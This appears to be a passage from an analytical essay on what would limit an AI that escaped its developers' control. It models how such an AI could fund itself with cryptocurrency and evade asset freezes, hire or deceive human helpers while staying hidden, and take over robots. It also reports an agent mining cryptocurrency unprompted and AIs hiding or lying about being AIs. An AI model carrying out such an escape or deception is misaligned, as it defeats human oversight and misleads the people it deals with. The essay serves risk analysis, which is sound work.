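Spending cryptocurrency is harder, because most sellers don't take it. Allen and colleagues say that it is not widely used for payments, although they think payments by AI agents are a promising use for it. Some companies that sell access to AI models already accept it. A payment standard called x402 lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, tokens that hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Another standard, AP2, introduced by Google and a group of payment companies, covers stablecoins and other cryptocurrencies. As these systems spread, an AI would be able to spend more of its balance.

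An AI without a legal identity also can't sign an enforceable contract, so sellers may worry that it won't pay. Marino and Juels explain that a "smart contract", a program that runs on a blockchain, can hold the money and release it automatically when the seller delivers. This works only if the program can verify delivery. It could confirm that a file had arrived, for example, but might not be able to check the file's quality.

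### Can authorities freeze the money?

Some critics of AI takeover scenarios argue that an AI that depends on money would be easy to stop, because governments can freeze assets and block transfers. The objection is strong when the money is in a bank. Marino and Juels agree that banks are a chokepoint where institutions and governments can monitor or stop payments and freeze accounts.

They argue that cryptocurrency was designed to avoid this. Many computers keep copies of the same ledger, so there is no bank for a court to order, and usually nobody can freeze an account or reverse a payment without controlling most of those computers.

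That is a good reply for coins that stay on the blockchain, but an AI needs to spend them. Authorities can require identity checks at the exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. They can also target "custodial" wallets, where a company holds the customer's keys. Stablecoin issuers can freeze or confiscate their coins, as Marino and Juels acknowledge. An AI would have to choose between coins that are hard to freeze but hard to spend, and stablecoins that more sellers may accept but that the issuer can take away.

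These controls have limits. Some exchanges enforce the identity rules poorly, and money launderers still use stablecoins even though issuers can freeze them. The authorities also have to know which accounts to freeze. Blockchain payments are public, but the accounts aren't listed under names, and Marino and Juels warn that an AI's ordinary trading might look like anybody else's.

An AI could probably keep some money out of others' reach but would pay extra to use it. In the 42-day example, losing 10% of its revenue to middlemen would slow the AI as much as a 10% pay cut, so each new copy would take 60 days. A successful freeze would do far more damage, but only to an AI that needed the money. If sellers refused its coins, the AI would face an access cap instead, and earning more of the same coins wouldn't help.

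The lack of a central authority can also hurt the AI. Lobstar Wilde had no bank to ask for its $450,000 back.

### The two edges of the band

An AI at the top of the band is supposed to be skilled enough to take anything digital without paying for it, but taking it still costs money. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in a test by Epoch AI, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser at a cost of about $1,000 per version. In the invented example, $1,000 would rent a machine for 500 hours. If the AI spent that much breaking into one machine, it would save money only if the owner didn't notice for three weeks. The cost per machine would be much lower if the same break-in worked on many machines, and higher if owners soon noticed and the AI had to start again.

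An agent can also earn money directly from hardware it doesn't pay for. Marino and Juels mention an agent under development at Alibaba that set out to mine cryptocurrency, using computing power to earn coins, though nobody had told it to. When somebody else pays for the hardware and electricity, almost everything an agent earns this way is profit.

But money can still be the main limit on an AI that gets all its computing free. The AI in the earlier model has $50m, and each of its units needs 10 processors and 5 people. If it no longer has to pay for processors, each unit costs $300,000 instead of $500,000. It can then run about 167 units instead of 100, and another $1m adds 3.3 units instead of two. Money remains the main limit until the AI has $120m, when it runs out of willing people.

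Software skill alone therefore takes an AI out of the top of the band only if its plans are almost entirely digital. An AI that could take any hardware it wanted might also be able to steal money. Its main limit would then probably be how much it could spend without getting caught.

Money also limits an AI that isn't skilled enough to cover its costs. If a copy loses $1 an hour, a gift of $1,000 keeps it running for about 42 days. If copies earn more than they cost to run, the same $1,000 pays for a new copy that can then pay for others. An AI that loses money may get much more from a small improvement in skill than from a large gift, since the improvement could make it profitable.

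The best public models of late 2026 are probably close to that line. They can do a large share of some kinds of freelance work, but they are expensive to run. An escaped copy would also have to compete for work with the same model, which clients could rent legally.

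## When people can be paid, and when they must trust the AI

An AI that covers its running costs can start to hire people. In the earlier model, people are three-fifths of the cost of each unit, and anyone who accepts $60,000 a year is as good as anyone else. But in some jobs it matters a lot whether the person believes in the employer, or at least expects it to keep its word.

Carlsmith lists four routes to human labor, which are payment, promises, persuasion and coercion, and they differ in how much of this belief they require. Payment requires the least, because someone who is paid every Friday loses at most a week's work if the employer disappears. Carlsmith includes people willing to do illegal things among those an AI could pay. They would probably charge more and might be more willing to cheat.

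A promise costs nothing today, but the helper has to believe that the AI will be able and willing to deliver the promised wealth, power or health. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman imagines a very capable AI bargaining with governments, which would find it hard to know whether its promises were true. He suggests that the AI could provide some immediate benefits that the governments could check. That would make its promises more believable, but it is a kind of advance payment, so the AI would need to have something to give.

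Persuaded people help because they want to. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Carlsmith's category covers both, but deceived helpers would be less dependable because they might turn against the AI when they learned the truth.

Coercion can be cheap too, but the victim wants it to stop and has a strong reason to go to the police, so an AI would have to keep watching anyone it had threatened.

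### What persuasion does to a budget

Persuasion can bring in volunteers. In the model, 300 volunteers allowed the AI with $50m to run 136 units instead of 100. Persuasion can also lower wages, since people often accept less from an employer whose aims they share. If the AI could hire people for $45,000 instead of $60,000, a unit would cost $425,000, and $50m would pay for almost 118 units without any volunteers.

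An AI can also simply ask for money. If it raised $5m from donors, it could run ten more units at the usual wage.

The AI with $300m had already run out of willing people, so cheaper labor would just leave it with more unspent money. Persuasion would help it only by getting more people to join.

### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade others for a living or for sport, using four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated how much they agreed with a position on a UK policy, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI trying to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

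The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the control group, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. AI also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points, although the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

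The AI seems to have won largely by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. An AI might therefore lose much of this advantage on the phone, where people can't take in words that quickly.

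In the fourth experiment, which involved real money, people chatted for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more than the control group.

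The AI tripled the canvassers' result, but as fundraising, the experiment would have lost money. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of their attention cost about £2, and each had only £1 to give. A real fundraiser would have to find people willing to listen without being paid. Those people might have more than £1 to give, but Linch (2026) warns in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that results for fractions of a pound may not apply to ordinary donations.

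AI can also persuade people to do things other than give money. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults took part in two experiments with real petitions. They counted as having signed only if they went to another website and entered their name and email address. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

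The approaches that got the most signatures differed from those that changed the most minds. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who didn't. An AI looking for volunteers would probably do better to find sympathizers than to convert opponents, so how much free help it can get may depend on how many people already like its cause, or the cause it claims to have.

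### What an opinion or a donation leaves open

A helper's enthusiasm may fade within months. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. The researchers also gave people from the donation experiment another £1 to divide, about four and a half months after the first, and could no longer detect any effect from the earlier conversation.

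An AI that needed somebody's help for a year might have to keep persuading them. This would be cheap, since an AI can talk to many people at once, but repeating the message may not work. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

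Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, so some people may have heard little of its case. Even so, an AI probably couldn't recruit many helpers by dropping hints while helping them with something else. It would do better to ask openly, but then people could refuse or ask who was behind the request.

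People in these experiments also risked little. A donor could lose £1 at most, and signing a petition takes a minute. Somebody who knowingly helps an AI escape its developers' control might lose their job or go to prison, and would have time to think about it and talk to friends.

People may also say that they trust an AI without acting any differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others decided alone. People rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they gave the charity an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after deciding alone, and those differences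 could easily be due to chance. This suggests that a high trust rating is weak evidence that somebody would take a risk for an AI, although the experiment didn't test how persuasive the AI could be, because its job was only to advise.

There isn't much sign of AI persuasion outside experiments either. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that political campaigns and intelligence agencies can use these models, so if the models were as persuasive in real life as they are in studies, we should see the effects. Tadepalli found no evidence of them. Linch defines persuasion broadly, including building relationships and influencing large groups, and guesses that AI is better at it than an ordinary person but worse than a typical professional.

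Linch also describes an exception. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and it did better than about 98% of users. It sometimes lied about who it was, for example by posing as a trauma counselor. But people on that forum have asked for an argument, whereas an AI looking for helpers would usually have to get people's attention first.

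### Jobs that need trust

Hired people can quit, do the work badly, keep the money or tell the police. Employers normally rely on contracts and courts to deal with some of these problems, but an AI without a legal identity can't sue. It could pay more than other employers, so that people would have more to lose by quitting or cheating. High pay is less useful for stopping people from going to the police, because a frightened employee may care more about staying out of prison than about the salary, and generous pay for routine work can make people suspicious.

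Some of what an AI might want can't be bought openly. A planning officer's approval, a security clearance and a vote on a company's board all depend on people who are supposed to refuse payment. Some of them do take bribes, but each time the AI offers one, someone could report it. To get these things honestly, the AI would have to convince officials that it deserved them, or work through someone they already trusted.

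Suppose that one of the five people in each unit has to know that they work for an AI, and that only 40 suitable people will agree to this. The AI with $50m can then run only 40 units, which cost $20m, and it has no use for the other $30m. Each additional suitable person who agreed would let it run one more unit, until it had found 60 more and money became the main limit again.

### How many people can keep a secret

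If the AI has to stay hidden, every person who knows about it adds to the risk. Suppose each informed helper has a 1% chance of reporting the AI at some point during its plan, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is

0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of informed helpers. With 100 helpers, the AI has about a 37% chance of staying secret. With 500, the chance is under 1%.

The AI with $50m has 500 people in its 100 units, so if they all know the truth, somebody will almost certainly report it. It could tell at most 68 people and still have at least an even chance of keeping the secret. That is enough to staff 13 units, which cost $6.5m. So even with plenty of willing workers, the AI could leave the other $43.5m unspent because it couldn't safely tell more people.

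The risk of exposure grows over time. If each helper has a 1% chance of reporting the AI in a given year, 100 helpers have only about a 5% chance of keeping the secret for three years. Loyalty greatly reduces the risk. If the AI could lower each helper's chance of reporting it from 1% to 0.1%, it could tell nearly 700 people and still have about an even chance of staying secret.

The assumption that helpers act independently is doubtful, because people who work together hear the same rumors and influence one another. Suppose instead that there is an even chance the AI has recruited a completely loyal group, and that otherwise each person has a 2% chance of reporting the AI. The average risk per person is still 1%, but 500 helpers would now keep the secret about half the time. How the AI chooses its helpers could then matter more than how many it has.

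A report doesn't always end the plan, since the police may not believe it or may be slow to act. This arithmetic also doesn't apply to an AI that people knowingly allow to operate in the open.

### Helpers who don't know

Most of an AI's helpers may never need to know whom they work for. Shulman suggests that an AI could contact people electronically and hire them under false pretenses. Many employees of ordinary companies couldn't name the owners, and this makes little difference to their work.

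This is a good reply to the secrecy problem. If only one person in ten had to know the truth, 68 informed helpers would be enough for 136 units. That is more units than $50m would pay for, so money would be the main limit again.

But keeping people ignorant is expensive. The AI might have to divide the work so that nobody sees too much of it, which leads to more handovers and mistakes. It also can't expect people to accept lower pay for a cause they have never heard of. If secrecy added 20% to the cost of each person, the AI with $50m could run only 89 units instead of 100.

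Uninformed helpers might also work out the truth. If each of 500 helpers had a one in 1,000 chance of discovering and reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39%. The few people who do know also gain power, since any of them could demand more money or threaten to talk.

### Can an AI win followers?

Some critics doubt that paid strangers could be enough for the largest plans. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler persuaded huge numbers of people to follow their orders, which the critics attribute mostly to personal presence, speeches and past successes, not to bribes and threats. An AI that communicates by text or video might struggle to inspire that kind of loyalty. It could use a person as its public face, but it would then depend on that person to keep everyone else loyal.

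Presence may matter less than the critics think, at least for changing opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research that found political messages only slightly more persuasive in video than in text. An AI may even be more persuasive when people know it is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people talked with an AI about matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some of them thought the AI was another participant. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it.

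Most people risk little by changing when they exercise, but some have taken real risks over an AI. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, and Google fired him after he said so publicly. A large plan would need far more people than one engineer, but an AI with a small plan might need only a few people like him.

Many people in history have also held power through somebody else, without an official title. Some lost it when the official ruler stopped listening to them. An AI in that position could have a very large budget and still be limited by one person's trust.

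Shared interests can replace loyalty for a while. According to Shulman, most of the forces that overthrew the Aztec empire were local allies of the Spanish, and the Spanish later subjugated these allies too. Patel gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who convinced southern conservatives for decades that he was on their side and then, as president, did the opposite of what they expected. But Johnson spent those decades dealing with people face to face, so his career also supports the critics. Shulman himself says that persuasion isn't a "magic weapon", because people often resist it.

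The critics' objection is strongest for plans that need people to fight, break the law or give up their careers. It is much weaker for plans that need accountants and programmers, who often work for companies they don't especially admire.

### Signs that trust is the main limit

Someone investigating an AI could look for these differences, although nobody has tested them on a real case:

| What to look at | An AI short of money | An AI short of trust |
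|---|---|---|
| What it does after receiving a lot of money | Soon hires more people | Hires few people for sensitive jobs, and its balance grows |
| What it offers people | Ordinary wages, or less if it can get away with it | Very high pay for a few positions, and people still refuse |
| Which projects it chooses | Cheap ones, even if many people have to know about them | Ones that few people have to know about, even if they cost more |
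| Whom it tries hardest to persuade | Customers, investors and donors | Officials, and the helpers who already know about it |
| Why it loses people | They find better pay elsewhere | They become suspicious or afraid |

Pay is the easiest of these to misread. An AI might offer three times the usual salary because the work is dangerous or the skill is rare, so its problem is still partly money. If doubling the salary fills the job, money was enough to get what the AI needed. But if the same people keep refusing, or ask who the employer is before they ask about the salary, the AI probably lacks their trust.

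The clearest evidence might come when employees accidentally find out that they have been working for an AI. If many of them resign at the same pay, the AI had been depending on their not knowing, and a larger budget may not be enough to replace them. If they stay, trust probably wasn't the AI's main limit.

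## What money can and cannot do for an AI without a body

Some people already work for an AI and don't mind. In *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, Andon Labs, a company that tests whether AI agents can run real businesses, describes telling its office agent, Bengt, to get a gym assembled. Bengt had a computer, a phone and a camera but no hands, so it found a worker online. It phoned him with instructions, watched him through the camera and paid him ten times the minimum wage. It didn't tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching. He guessed from its voice that it was an AI, and he told Andon Labs afterwards that he had no complaints.

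An AI like Bengt has to buy all its physical work, as labor, equipment or services, which makes its plans more expensive. Suppose that two of the five people in each unit of the earlier model do physical work, and that an AI wants to run 130 units. An AI with its own robots wouldn't need those two people. Apart from the robots' running costs, each unit would cost it $380,000 and the whole plan $49.4m, so an AI with $50m wouldn't need more money. An AI without a body would need $65m for the same plan. With $50m it could run only 100 units, and money would be its main limit.

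An extra $1m buys an AI without a body two units, while an AI with its own robots could get 2.6 for the same money if it wanted to grow. But the AI without a body needs more money before money stops limiting it.

### What AI agents have paid for

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge. The founders signed a lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna found painters and contractors, then hired shop staff, paying one person $24 an hour and two others $22. Luna needed the staff because it couldn't stock shelves, open the shop or guard against shoplifters.

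These wages are high compared with the hourly cost of a cheap model. The MiniMax model mentioned earlier costs about $1 an hour to run, so an hour of a shop assistant's time costs as much as running the model for 22 hours. An AI that runs on cheap models could easily spend most of its budget on physical work.

Smaller errands can cost more per hour. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions advertisements offering $30 an hour to count pigeons and $75 an hour to deliver gummies. It also describes an agent that noticed beer was running low at a convention it was helping to run and paid somebody to bring more. The Decoder reported that another agent had no arms, so it offered $100 for someone to hold up a sign in public.

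Offering money doesn't guarantee that a job gets done. *Rent-a-Human* (Landes) describes a $40 parcel pickup that attracted 30 applicants but still had not been completed. Employees also need managing. Luna, an AI store manager, scheduled staff so badly that its shop had to close for three days, and the shop lost $13,000 in its first weeks. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna later dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the rules it had written.

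All of Andon Labs' agents also have the company's backing. Luna's staff are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). An escaped AI couldn't offer that guarantee, so it might have to pay more or settle for short jobs like Bengt's.

### Permits and practical knowledge

Luna, an AI that runs a San Francisco boutique, had enough money to open the shop but still needed people's help with the paperwork. One of the founders said they had helped it sign the lease and that it sometimes struggled with permits (SFist, *New Boutique In SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run By AI*, 2026).

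Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had similar requirements. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café's agent, Mona, read the lease and listed urgent tasks, including registering as a food business, getting the landlord's approval and paying a $13,000 deposit. A larger budget would have helped only with the deposit.

Permits for a drug laboratory or a power station are harder to get than permits for a café. Regulators want to know who is in charge, and guards check who comes in. An AI without a legal identity may be unable to get any access to such places, however much money it has. It could try to buy a company that already has a license, but the regulator might then investigate the new owner.

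Practical knowledge is easier to buy if it is common. The AI Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no stove (Willison, 2026). When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Its baristas knew these things, and an ordinary wage was enough to get their advice.

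Some physical skills are rare. People learn them through years of practice and can't fully explain them in writing, so economists call them tacit. Suppose only 30 people know how to keep a certain machine working, and all of them have jobs. An AI might hire a few by offering very high pay. But if it needed 60, it would have to wait for more people to learn, and the only teachers might be the 30 it was trying to hire.

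### When waiting is the limit

Some physical work takes a certain amount of time whatever an AI spends. Suppose an AI wants to make a new kind of battery (the times and costs here are invented). Building the factory takes 18 months, and testing whether the battery wears out takes 24. The AI can do both at once, but then needs three months to start production. So:

time to first battery = the longer of (building time, testing time) + 3 months

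If the AI doubles its budget from $100m to $200m, it can pay for extra shifts and finish the factory in 12 months instead of 18. But the battery still has to spend 24 months in testing, so the factory stands empty for a year instead of six months, and the first battery still comes off the line after 27 months.

Losing money might not matter either. If a court froze part of the original $100m and building slowed to 24 months, the AI would still finish on time. A faster test would help much more. If the test gave a reliable answer in 18 months, the AI would save six months without spending anything extra, though the factory would then become the slower part and money would matter again.

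The AI could use the extra money to test two designs at once. If each has an independent 50% chance of lasting, the chance that at least one works rises from 50% to 75%. The AI would be less likely to need another two-year test, so its average wait would fall. But even if everything went well, it couldn't finish in less than 27 months.

Money can also save an AI time when someone else has already done the slow work. The AI might buy a finished factory or license a battery that has passed its tests, so it would not have to build everything from nothing. This works only when the thing already exists and its owner will sell or license it.

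Digital work usually has much shorter lead times. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes FrontierML, a benchmark that gives agents $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing for each of 21 machine-learning tasks. The agents have a 12-hour session, and the stronger ones reliably produced better results with more money. They could rent computing and use it the same day. An AI used to this kind of work might badly overestimate how much a large budget would speed up a factory.

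An outside observer could mistake an AI's long wait for a lack of trust, since money would pile up in both cases. An AI that is waiting would have no trouble filling jobs. It would probably pay extra for fast delivery, buy existing companies and run several trials at once. It would also have to stay hidden, or keep people's permission, for longer than an AI with a purely digital plan.

### RAND's study of extinction

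Physical limits are central to a 2025 study by RAND, an American think tank. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

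They looked at three possible means:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, people are so numerous and spread out that some would probably survive.
- **Engineered diseases.** They couldn't rule this out. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
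- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. The team considered this a true extinction threat, but, as The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) notes, the report says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

The team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that objective, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded or deceived people while avoiding detection, and could survive without human maintainers.

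Money isn't on the list, although it could help with some of the items. For example, an AI could pay people to operate equipment for it. But the report, which The Sociable quotes, says that once a disease had killed enough people, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI's money would then be worthless, because the maintainers would be dead and nobody would be left to accept it. Money could help only if the AI spent it beforehand on power stations, repair robots and spare parts that would keep working without people.

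*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people make about AI risk, includes one based on an AI's dependence on people. It holds that AI will become superintelligent before it can maintain itself, so if it caused civilization to collapse, it would eventually stop running, while some people would survive. The order of events is doubtful, and the argument fails if capable robots arrive first or if a superintelligent AI can wait for them. The argument also assumes that the AI understands its dependence on people. An AI that misjudged this could still do enormous harm before it stopped running.

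### Gaining power is easier than causing extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND used the wrong threshold, because people who seize power rarely kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 7,800.

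This is a strong objection to using RAND's conclusion as a general reassurance. An AI that took power and kept people alive wouldn't need to survive without human maintainers, find isolated communities, or make the planet uninhabitable. But the Dutch example makes taking power look easier than it would be for an AI without a body. The German army had already invaded, and the bombing was a threat of more bombing. An AI would first need people or machines that could carry out its threats, or some peaceful way to gain power.

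The Observatory also suggests that an AI could hire people for physical tasks, and criticizes RAND for assuming that it would need capable robots. They may disagree less than it seems, since according to The Sociable's summary of RAND's report, an AI could use either human assistance or robots to act in the physical world. Robots become essential if the AI's plan kills the people it relies on, but a plan to gain power doesn't have to kill them.

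RAND's finding therefore applies only in part. An AI seeking power would still have to control physical systems and avoid or overcome resistance, and it would probably depend on human maintainers for a long time, which gives people some leverage over it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling humans and AIs as two populations. In the model, AIs that rely entirely on people to restore them can last only as long as those people do, but sufficiently autonomous AIs can keep multiplying while the human population declines.

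### How far robots could replace hired people

Robots could end this dependence, but most of them do narrow jobs. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) counted millions already in use, including self-driving cars, drones, and household and business robots. It cites a forecast by the research firm ABI that shipments of mobile robots will reach 2.8 million by 2030. When the paper came out in September 2025, the market for humanoid robots was still young, many of its leading companies were Chinese, and the AI models meant to give robots general skills had many unsolved problems.

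In San Francisco in April 2026, visitors could take a driverless Waymo taxi, but Luna had to hire people to put candles on a shelf. Driving is a single task that engineers have worked on for many years, while shop work is a mixture of small tasks that change from day to day. An AI with money for general physical work would therefore mostly have hired people.

Whether a robot is worth its price depends on how reliable it is. Suppose a robot can do the work of a $22-an-hour shop assistant, lasts for 10,000 working hours and costs $2 an hour in electricity and repairs (the robot's figures are invented). An AI could pay up to $200,000 for it without losing money. If the robot worked at half a person's speed, it would be worth only $90,000. If it also needed a person to stand by for a quarter of the time, it would be worth $35,000. A cheap robot that keeps getting stuck could easily cost more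 than the person it replaces.

### Robots the AI doesn't have to buy

An AI might not need to buy robots. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of them could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI or a person using one. They worry most about future robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and a powerful onboard computer. Mobility and skilled hands would let a robot do many jobs it wasn't sold for, and the computer could let an advanced AI run inside it.

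They point out that a hacked Roomba, a small robot vacuum, could do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. They therefore propose that manufacturers leave out any feature a robot doesn't need for its job, and that robots accept software updates only while plugged into an authorized charging station. But they acknowledge that the features that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, so wide bans would be costly and hard to enforce.

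*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior officials on the US National Security Council dealing with a massive cyberattack. They then learned that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents, which had also gained control of robots, drones, and water and power systems. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

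The exercises tested how officials might respond, so they are not evidence that an AI could take over so much equipment. Owners would notice some of the missing robots, and the stolen machines would still need charging and repair. Until robots can repair one another, an AI with a large stolen fleet would depend on mechanics and spare parts, and it might have to pay for both.

### Why robots would first make money matter more

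Cheap, capable robots would probably help an AI with money before they made money unnecessary. The AI in the earlier example has $50m and wants to run 130 units, each with two people doing physical work. If only 100 suitable people are available, it can run 50 units and has $25m left over, so its main limit is physical action.

If it could then buy robots that did the same work for $60,000 a year each, it could spend the other $25m and run 100 units, and money would again be its main limit. If it could use enough robots without paying for them, it could run all 130 units and have money left over.

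| Physical work available | Units run | Money left over | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, no robots | 50 | $25m | Physical action |
| 100 people, and robots for sale at $60,000 a year | 100 | None | Money |
| Enough robots that the AI can use without paying | 130 | $0.6m | None within this plan |

The last AI still spends $49.4m on processors and on people who do other work, so it would soon run short of money with a larger plan. Free robots would remove its need for money only if they could also supply its hardware and electricity and it no longer needed people for anything else.

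An AI that no longer depended on people would have little reason to trade with them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that an AI's gains from such trade fall to zero as its dependence on people ends. People could no longer restrain it by refusing to work for it or sell to it, or by freezing its bank account.

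## When hardware cannot be had at any price

The people who sell and rent out computers have a lot of power over an AI until it can make its own hardware. Compute is the closest thing to money that an AI uses. If an AI with spare cash can find a seller, it can rent a server and have another copy of itself working the same day, whereas a human business has to advertise, interview and train before it gets another useful worker. If the copy earns more than it costs to run, the AI soon recovers the money it spent.

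### Raising the price or choosing the customers

When there aren't enough processors for everyone, sellers can raise the price or choose which customers to supply. Being at the mercy of the sellers' choice would be much worse for an AI with money than a higher price.

The AI in the earlier model has $50m and needs 10 processors and 5 people for each unit. Suppose a shortage doubles the price of a processor from $20,000 a year to $40,000, but anyone who pays that price can still get one. Each unit now costs $700,000, so the AI can run 71 units instead of 100. Money is still its main limit, because another $1m would add about 1.4 units.

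Sellers might instead keep the price at $20,000 but sell the AI only 500 processors because they have promised the rest to other customers. Access is then the binding constraint, and $25m of the AI's money goes unspent, as in the earlier example.

The reason for an access cap determines how firm it is. If other customers have reserved the processors under long contracts, some of them may sublet at a profit. If the seller requires proof of identity, a higher offer doesn't help and may look suspicious, so the AI needs somebody who can pass the check and will rent on its behalf. A legal ban deters honest sellers, but a few others will take the risk for a higher price.

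Resale can therefore make money, rather than access, the main limit again. Even at ten times the normal price, each extra unit would cost $2.3m, and the AI's unspent $25m would buy about 11. The cash is useless for buying more units only if nobody will resell.

An AI can also be priced out of hardware even when nobody refuses to deal with it. AI companies have better models, bulk discounts and customers who trust them, so they can usually earn more from each processor than the AI can. If a company earns $5 from an hour of a processor's time and the AI earns $3, the rent could settle at $4. The AI would then fail the break-even condition and lose $1 an hour on every copy.

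### What it takes to run a model

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters ran on one A100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. A model with 122 billion parameters needed two of the newer H100s. Much larger models are also free to download. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists one, Kimi K2, with 1,000 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 1,000 gigabytes. The first paper's A100s and H100s hold 80 gigabytes each, so Kimi K2 would need at least 13 of them, or two servers if each server has eight.

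The invented price of $20,000 a year for a processor is about $2.28 an hour. If every chip cost that much, the hardware for each model would cost:

| Size of model | Chips | Cost per year | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 1 | $20,000 | $2.28 |
| 122 billion parameters | 2 | $40,000 | $4.57 |
| 1,000 billion parameters | 16 | $320,000 | $36.53 |

The largest model costs less per copy when many copies run on the same chips, because they can share one stored set of parameters. If 100 copies shared the 16 chips, each would cost about 37 cents an hour. But the AI would have to rent all 16 chips to run even one copy, so it would get that rate only if it had work for all 100. With $30,000, it might be able to run the large model for no more than five weeks. Keeping 100 copies running for a year would take about $320,000.

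Some hardware is much cheaper to rent outside the big cloud companies. Allen and colleagues describe networks that pay people in cryptocurrency for renting out scattered machines. In late 2025, Theta Network advertised savings of 50–70% on A100s and H100s, and Akash Network reported average savings of 70–85% compared with Amazon's cloud. An 85% discount would cut the hypothetical $20,000 price to $3,000. These are the networks' own figures, though, and Allen and colleagues say the industry still needs more rigorous cost comparisons.

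The machines in these networks usually communicate over the public internet, which is slow. This hardly affects a copy of the AI that fits on one machine, but it is a serious problem for training, where many chips have to keep exchanging results and one slow machine can hold up all the others.

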